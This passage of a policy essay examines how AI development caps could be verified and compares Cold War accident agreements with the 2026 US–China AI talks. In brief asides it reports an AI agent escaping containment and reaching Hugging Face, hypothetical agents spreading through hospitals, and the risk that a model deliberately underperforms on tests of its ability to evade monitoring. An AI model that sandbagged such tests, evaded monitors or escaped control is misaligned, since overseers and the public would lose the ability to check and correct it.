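Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied four days later. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own figures, but listed three drawbacks of relying on this one. The first is that developers measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, and before reinforcement learning, when it learns to solve problems by trial and reward. Much of the recent progress has come from the second stage. Faisal gives the figures Kaplan used for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of a general capability index:

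| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. It would have erred in both directions at once.

凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the other two drawbacks Kaplan sees. A company could change its training so that the model's loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to make a model behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

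Kaplan works for OpenAI's closest rival, but other evidence supports the first point. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score similarly on OpenAI's chart, despite almost three years of progress between them. He also notes that scores depend on how each company divides text into tokens and which text it uses. Comparing two companies' scores could therefore repeat the mistake of judging Soviet nuclear tests as if they had taken place in Nevada's rock. An inspector could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for differences in tokens, but would need access to unreleased models.

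Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much a cap on perplexity would slow progress. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the capability of the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If that holds elsewhere, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would necessarily hold, particularly once companies facing a cap put all their effort into other methods. Still, halving the speed would give safety researchers about twice as long to prepare for a given level of capability, which would be useful, though much less so than a halt.

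Kaplan wants to track three more things: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these would cover the gap that o3 exposes. But tracking them would require outsiders to work inside AI companies, and a skilful model could deliberately do badly on tests of its ability to evade monitoring. That ability is still the measure most closely related to loss of control, so if a treaty covers only one of the four, it should probably be that one.

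### Checking a rival's computers

American and Chinese companies might accept such measurements from auditors they had hired, but their governments would want to check each other. Scher and colleagues think verifying a cap on computing power is practical because the chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them.

Under the companion text, states would have 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, into declared facilities. They would update a register of these chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any. To establish what the chips were doing, inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the declared work elsewhere to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hamper large-scale training while letting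 people use finished models.

Finding every chip is harder than watching the declared ones. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s at half capacity could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in just over three weeks. At the draft's prices, those chips would cost about $31 million, which either government could easily afford. Scher and colleagues therefore also rely on supply records, electricity use, spies and whistleblowers. The companion text would offer whistleblowers asylum and allow up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country.

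A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues identifies six largely independent ways to verify compliance with AI agreements, so if one failed, another might still catch a violation. One uses security features built into chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on people, including whistleblowers. None is ready, and engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the devices. Scher and colleagues agree that remote checks are at an early stage, and they propose starting by giving inspectors constant physical access.

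Such access could expose military secrets or users' data, though much less than the safety certificates discussed earlier would. An inspector can measure how much work a chip is doing without learning how a model reasons or where its safeguards fail. This is a strong argument for counting computing power, even though it is a flawed measure of danger.

Research bans are the hardest part of the MIRI design to verify. Scher and colleagues think it helps that few people have the necessary skills. They put the number in the thousands or tens of thousands, and inspectors could interview these people and track where they work. Several of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed feared that enforcing red lines would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance, and tracking scientists' movements is the kind of measure they had in mind.

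### The price of a line that binds

Governments could easily agree to cap training at 10³⁰ operations, since that is far more than they could use today. A cap of 10²⁴ would restrict them immediately, but they would have to give something up. Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their own proposal: lost benefits from better AI, damage to industry and financial markets, the risk of leaked secrets, and the end of America's lead. Their proposal would also let states use sabotage or military force against a forbidden project as a last resort.

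Supporters of red lines said that rivals could readily agree not to lose control because nobody wants to. That is true of the nine-word clause, which imposes no obligations, but rivals agree less readily to a clause that does. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to accept a halt.

A treaty could limit development in stages, which would be a middle course between imposing no burden and giving up decades of progress. States could begin by registering chips and large training runs, then require audits, and only later impose a low cap. MIRI offers a staged version of its own agreement along these lines. Small steps would change behaviour a little and make larger ones easier to verify. But a government that accepts registration has not promised to accept a cap, so the process could stop at the least demanding stage.

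A limit set above current practice can also become restrictive later without any new agreement. In 1967 the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, before either depended on having them there. A cap somewhat above today's largest training runs would likewise be easy to accept now and would constrain developers as they approached it. Governments may withdraw once the cap starts to constrain them. The United States withdrew in 2002 from its treaty limiting missile defences, once it wanted a defence that the treaty forbade.

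A stronger reply is that a state gives up less when its rival accepts the same limits than when it limits itself alone. In the earlier example, a state with 1,000 units to lose raced despite an expected loss of 20, because racing was worth 5 units in itself and another 20 for keeping its rival out of the lead. If a treaty reliably stops the rival too, the state gives up only 5 units and avoids the expected loss of 20. Altman and Brockman make a similar case from experience, saying that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped, "at a real competitive cost".

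This does not help every state. A state with only 100 units to lose would give up 5 to avoid an expected loss of 2, or of 4 if its rival's racing endangered it as much as its own did. The leader also has more to lose from a cap than the follower, because the cap gives the follower time to catch up. And the saving exists only if each government believes that the other has stopped, so it depends on the inspectors. But the reply is right for a state that fears both disaster and its rival, because that state would lose less under the treaty than by racing.

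States could also agree to a conditional limit, promising to halt only if a test shows that people can no longer monitor a model, or only once certain other states have joined. A government that considers the danger exaggerated should find this easy to accept, since it expects never to have to halt. Its consent is real and may still constrain it later. But if a test goes badly and a great deal of money depends on the result, the government will dispute the test, and with today's evaluations it will often have reasonable grounds to do so.

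States can reduce that problem by agreeing in advance on the test, who judges it and what would let development resume. MIRI's conditions for lifting its halt include years of success in solving alignment problems and broad agreement that the methods work. A determined sceptic could dispute forever whether these had been met. A narrower condition, such as catching a model's attempts to evade its monitors in a set share of trials, would be easier to settle. A government could still withdraw from the agreement, but it would have to do so just after failing a test it had helped to write.

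## What rival powers have agreed about accidents and about AI

Between September 1971 and June 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union signed three agreements to prevent a collision or a nuclear war that neither side wanted. Readers who suspect that such agreements are empty can look at what each one required the two governments to do, and at how each side could tell whether the other had done it.

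### Accidental nuclear war, 1971

The agreement of 30 September 1971 begins by obliging each side to maintain and improve, "as it deems necessary", its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use of its nuclear weapons. This is an obligation of conduct, but each government judged for itself whether it was doing enough, and neither could inspect the other's locks and codes. The United States did keep improving its safeguards, but it had started fitting coded locks to its weapons in the early 1960s, so it is hard to credit the agreement with the later improvements.

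The duties to notify are more exact. Each side had to tell the other:

- immediately, about any accident or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of war
- immediately, if its warning systems picked up unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create such a risk
- in advance, about any planned missile launch that would leave its territory in the other's direction

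A government can check for itself whether the other is meeting its duty to give notice of launches, because its radars and satellites will detect the missile with or without a warning. In 1988 the two countries extended this duty, agreeing to give at least 24 hours' notice of every strategic ballistic missile launch, in any direction.

The record on false alarms is worse. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at the American air defence headquarters, and for several minutes the screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The story reached the newspapers, and Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Jimmy Carter to complain. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that the satellites were wrong, and the incident did not become public until the 1990s. Each government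 could argue that it had kept the agreement, which required a message only if the event could create a risk of war and let the side that had the false alarm judge whether it could.

Soviet leaders became more candid when they had their own reasons to be. In October 1986 an explosion crippled a Soviet submarine carrying nuclear missiles near Bermuda, and Mikhail Gorbachev informed Ronald Reagan the next day. The agreement had not changed, but Gorbachev had just dealt with the Chernobyl disaster and was about to meet Reagan in Reykjavik.

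### Collisions at sea, 1972

By the late 1960s American and Soviet warships were shadowing each other across the world. Some captains cut across the bows of the other side's ships and pointed guns at them, and aircraft flew low over the decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past an American aircraft carrier and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew.

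Neither navy wanted these collisions, so a treaty that said "No Party's ships shall collide" would have been as empty as the nine-word ban. The Incidents at Sea agreement, which the two navies negotiated and their chiefs signed in Moscow in May 1972, instead deals with the manoeuvres that lead to collisions. Among other things, it requires crews to:

- follow the international rules for avoiding collisions
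- stay well clear of the other side's ships, including when watching them
- never simulate an attack by aiming guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship
- never shine searchlights on the other ship's bridge or launch objects towards it
- never perform aerobatics over the other side's ships or drop things near them

Each item is something a captain or pilot decides to do, and people on the other ship can see and photograph it. An act could break the rules even if nobody got hurt. The rules therefore meet the objector's own condition for a rule that constrains. The two governments had tolerated the harassment that caused collisions, though they had not chosen the collisions themselves. A comparable rule for AI might forbid developers to test hacking agents on computers with any route to the internet. It would have applied to OpenAI before its agents reached Hugging Face.

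The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed minimum distances, but the Americans refused, so the main rule, "well clear", is vague. The navies dealt with this by discussing individual incidents, which they reported through the naval attachés at their embassies and which delegations of officers reviewed each year. In 1973 they added a protocol to protect civilian ships from mock attacks. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when Washington cut back many other contacts.

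*A Quiet Success for Arms Control*, a 1985 article by the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones, gives the usual figures of more than 100 serious incidents a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. The fall of about 60 percent is impressive, but the figures come from only one side, the US Navy, and its officers' idea of a serious incident may have changed over fifteen years.

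Something other than the agreement could also have caused the fall in incidents. The number was still well below its old level in 1983, when relations between the superpowers were terrible again, so the improvement in relations in the early 1970s doesn't explain the fall well. A more plausible alternative is that the Soviet navy, which was new to distant oceans in the 1960s, became more experienced. Nobody can separate that from the effect of the rules, though experience alone seems unlikely to have stopped crews from aiming guns at each other.

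The agreement did little to prevent collisions that a government intended. In February 1988 two Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters that the Soviet Union claimed as its own and the United States said any ship could pass through. The agreement also did little about submerged submarines. In 1984 a Soviet submarine collided with the carrier *Kitty Hawk*, whose crew had not seen it.

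### A promise to prevent nuclear war, 1973

The agreement that Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed on 22 June 1973 is much closer to a bare outcome ban. They agreed to avoid military confrontations and to act so as to "exclude the outbreak of nuclear war" between their countries, and between either country and any other. They did not say which weapons, deployments or manoeuvres either side would have to give up.

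If a risk of nuclear conflict appears, one article does require the two governments to "immediately enter into urgent consultations" and make every effort to avert it.

A test came within four months, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973. Soviet leaders had known for several days that war was coming and had flown their civilians out without warning Washington. The two governments did consult during the war, and Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State, flew to Moscow to negotiate a ceasefire. But on 24 October Brezhnev threatened to act alone in the Middle East, and that night the United States put its forces, including its nuclear forces, on a higher alert without consulting him first.

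No nuclear war broke out after the pledge, so both governments could say they had kept it. But this is no evidence that the pledge worked, because none had broken out in the previous 24 years either, when both sides also had the bomb. Downs and colleagues made the same point about easy treaties. The consultations are slightly better evidence, but two superpowers backing opposite sides in a war would very probably have talked without the pledge.

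### Human control over nuclear weapons, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The sentence limits use and hardly covers accidents, although it reads like a ban on losing control. An AI system that fed false warnings to a president could help start a nuclear war even if a human kept full control of the decision.

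The statement also had no obvious effect on either country's conduct. Neither had announced a plan to automate its launch decisions, and neither gained the right to inspect the other's command system. A general who later proposed such a plan would have to explain why the president should break a public promise. That might influence a debate within the government, but nobody outside it would know.

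### The Washington summit of September 2026

The next round of talks began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in Manhattan and proposed that their countries alert each other to AI incidents that threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal left out export controls on chips. According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the talks and an emergency hotline were meant to produce a consensus on the main risks, including agents that are out of control. The two governments best placed to cause an accidental loss of control therefore planned to discuss it.

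Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the talks took place within the two countries' regular trade consultations. The officials in charge were responsible for tariffs, whereas the admirals who negotiated about ships in 1972 understood ships.

Trump and Xi met at the White House four days later. In his post that morning about leaving AI as it was, Trump added that this was "China's position also", as Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, although his Treasury Secretary was already negotiating with China about AI.

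The two governments issued separate texts on AI instead of a joint one, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In them, the governments agree to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls these "SI" incidents, for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. It said that China had agreed to use the term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but the Chinese text calls them AI incidents.

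China's account of the leaders' meeting also contains the official sentence closest to the nine-word ban: "AI must be kept under human control." The White House summary of what the leaders agreed on AI listed the dialogue and the channel but left out this sentence. Like Xi's remark at the White House, it specifies an outcome but no action.

Bengio had told the UN Security Council a day earlier that the goal was AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Under that wording, a government would have to demonstrate its control, but Xi's version omits "demonstrably".

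The channel does require a small action. The two governments must build it, and each will know whether the other has. But they have not said when either must use it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* notes that public statements also do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The 1971 agreement had both a hotline and a list of events that required a message, while the United States and China have so far agreed only on a hotline.

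Who receives a warning can matter as much as what triggers it. In January 1995 Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising off Norway and took it for a possible American missile. Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before the operators realised that the rocket was carrying scientific instruments. Norway had warned the Russian government weeks earlier, but nobody had told the radar crews. Similarly, if an American lab's AI agents were spreading through Chinese hospitals, a warning sent to a trade official on a Friday evening might not reach the people who could respond in time.

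The two governments may also disagree about what counts as an incident. Lonergan (2026) notes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's leaders see AI as a danger to Communist Party rule as well as to international security. They might treat a chatbot that spread forbidden political ideas as a serious incident, while the United States would be unlikely to send an alert about it.

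### The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026

In a speech on 10 November, before the leaders met again, Bessent said that a new dialogue in Shenzhen would cover methods for testing advanced models and a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods would be progress, because a government that knew how its rival tested models would have some idea of what the rival might miss.

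Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and he counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
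- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- Nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved.

These versions would constrain an army very differently. An AI system that redirected supply trucks without asking anyone would violate the first version but neither of the others. A drone swarm that chose its own targets after an officer ordered the attack might satisfy the third version but violate the first. An army could also satisfy the word "involved" on paper as easily as it could the Beijing scientists' requirement of human approval.

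In any of these versions, the understanding requires armed forces to put a person into the decision. Like the 2024 statement, it limits use, but it applies well beyond nuclear weapons. It would prevent some accidents, such as an AI system starting a battle after misreading a radar signal, but would do less about a system that stopped obeying after a human had properly approved its mission.

*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the report of the meeting by China's state news agency Xinhua, does not confirm Bessent's account. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks, and should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report mentions neither military decisions nor the incident channel. China may have agreed to what Bessent described and thought it unremarkable,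 or it may have agreed to something vaguer. One official's television interview is much weaker evidence of what two governments have promised than the matching accounts of 2024.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work. It would be hard to verify in any case, because an inspector who examined a drone could not tell from its software whether an officer would be in charge of it during a war, and neither army is likely to let the other watch.

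The dialogue seems to have produced little that either government wanted to announce. Xinhua reports no results from it, and the achievement Bessent described was the military understanding. The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship, which could include AI. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows that their public positions were still far apart on the day they met.

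### Which clauses require an action

Rival powers have often agreed to take steps to deal with accidents, but they have also signed or announced some statements that commit them to almost nothing.

| Text | Clause | What it requires | Can the other side check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Improve safeguards "as it deems necessary" | An action, but each side decides how much | No |
| 1971 | Report accidents and false alarms that could lead to war | An action, if the side concerned sees a risk | Rarely |
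| 1971 | Announce missile launches towards the other side | An action | Yes |
| 1972 | Stay clear, and do not simulate attacks | Specific conduct | Yes, from the other ship |
| 1972 | Review incidents every year | An action | Yes |
| 1973 | Exclude nuclear war | An outcome only | Only if it fails |
| 1973 | Consult urgently when there is a risk | An action | Yes |
| 2024 | Keep human control over nuclear use | Not handing over the decision | Hardly |
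| September 2026 | Keep AI under human control (Chinese text) | An outcome only | Only if it fails, and perhaps not then |
| September 2026 | Hold a dialogue in November | An action | Yes |
| September 2026 | Set up an incident channel | Building it, with no stated duty to use it | Yes, as to whether it exists |
| November 2026 | Involve humans in military decisions (Bessent's account) | An action of uncertain scope | Hardly |

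The naval rules are the only ones in the table with numerical evidence of a large change in behaviour. They were specific, and each side could see when the other broke them. They also required little sacrifice, since a navy could point its guns elsewhere without giving up any ships or any stretch of ocean. They show that states don't always have to choose between limits that change little and limits that require large sacrifices, though equally undemanding rules may not be enough for AI.

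### How much the 2026 measures are worth

Lonergan, writing before the Shenzhen meeting, argues that the September measures are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. Confidence-building measures are voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate, so that an accident is less likely to escalate into war. She says the September measures would not slow AI development in either country or change which is ahead, and that they include no means of verification or enforcement.

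Her classification of the channel as a confidence-building measure seems right. Such measures mainly deal with what happens after something has gone wrong. If Chinese AI agents broke into an American power company by mistake, a quick and believable message from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an attack. That would be valuable even if the channel did nothing to keep the agents from escaping. But the channel gives developers no new reason to guard against losing control.

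Bessent said the aim was to move "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. More transparency could also encourage restraint, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. An incident channel would have that effect only if its reports were fairly detailed, and neither government has published anything that requires such reports.

Some observers rate the measures more highly. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the working-level talks and military contacts suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two sides had also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. The yearly naval reviews support his view that routine contact between specialists can continue through a year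 of poor political relations.

Sarah Kreps, director of the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, was more doubtful. She told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the September summit ended without a formal AI agreement, and urges the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. In Beijing, China Daily welcomed the dialogue in an editorial but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again.

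Amodei had recommended a different order to the Security Council in September. As Roytburg reports, he wanted countries to start with small prohibitions that everyone could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and only then build a global alert system. The United States and China have started with the alerts, which is easier because neither has to give anything up. But when the first alert arrives, the recipient will have no agreed way to check whether it is true.

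The two countries' own record at sea is a reason for caution. In 1998 they agreed to hold regular talks on maritime safety but set no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for eleven days. In 2014 the two militaries adopted rules of behaviour in a non-binding memorandum that resembles the 1972 agreement in many respects. Even so, the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of its aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

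Similar rules probably worked worse with China because it objects to any American surveillance near its coast, whereas the Soviet Union watched American ships in the same way and wanted to continue. A government is more willing to follow safety rules for an activity it accepts than for one it wants to stop. The United States and China both want to build advanced AI, so the Soviet case may be the better guide in this respect.

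The Chinese case is a better guide to how long a channel stays open. China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and did not resume them until 2024. In February 2023, when American forces shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue began within trade talks, and in September the two governments could extend their tariff truce by only two months.
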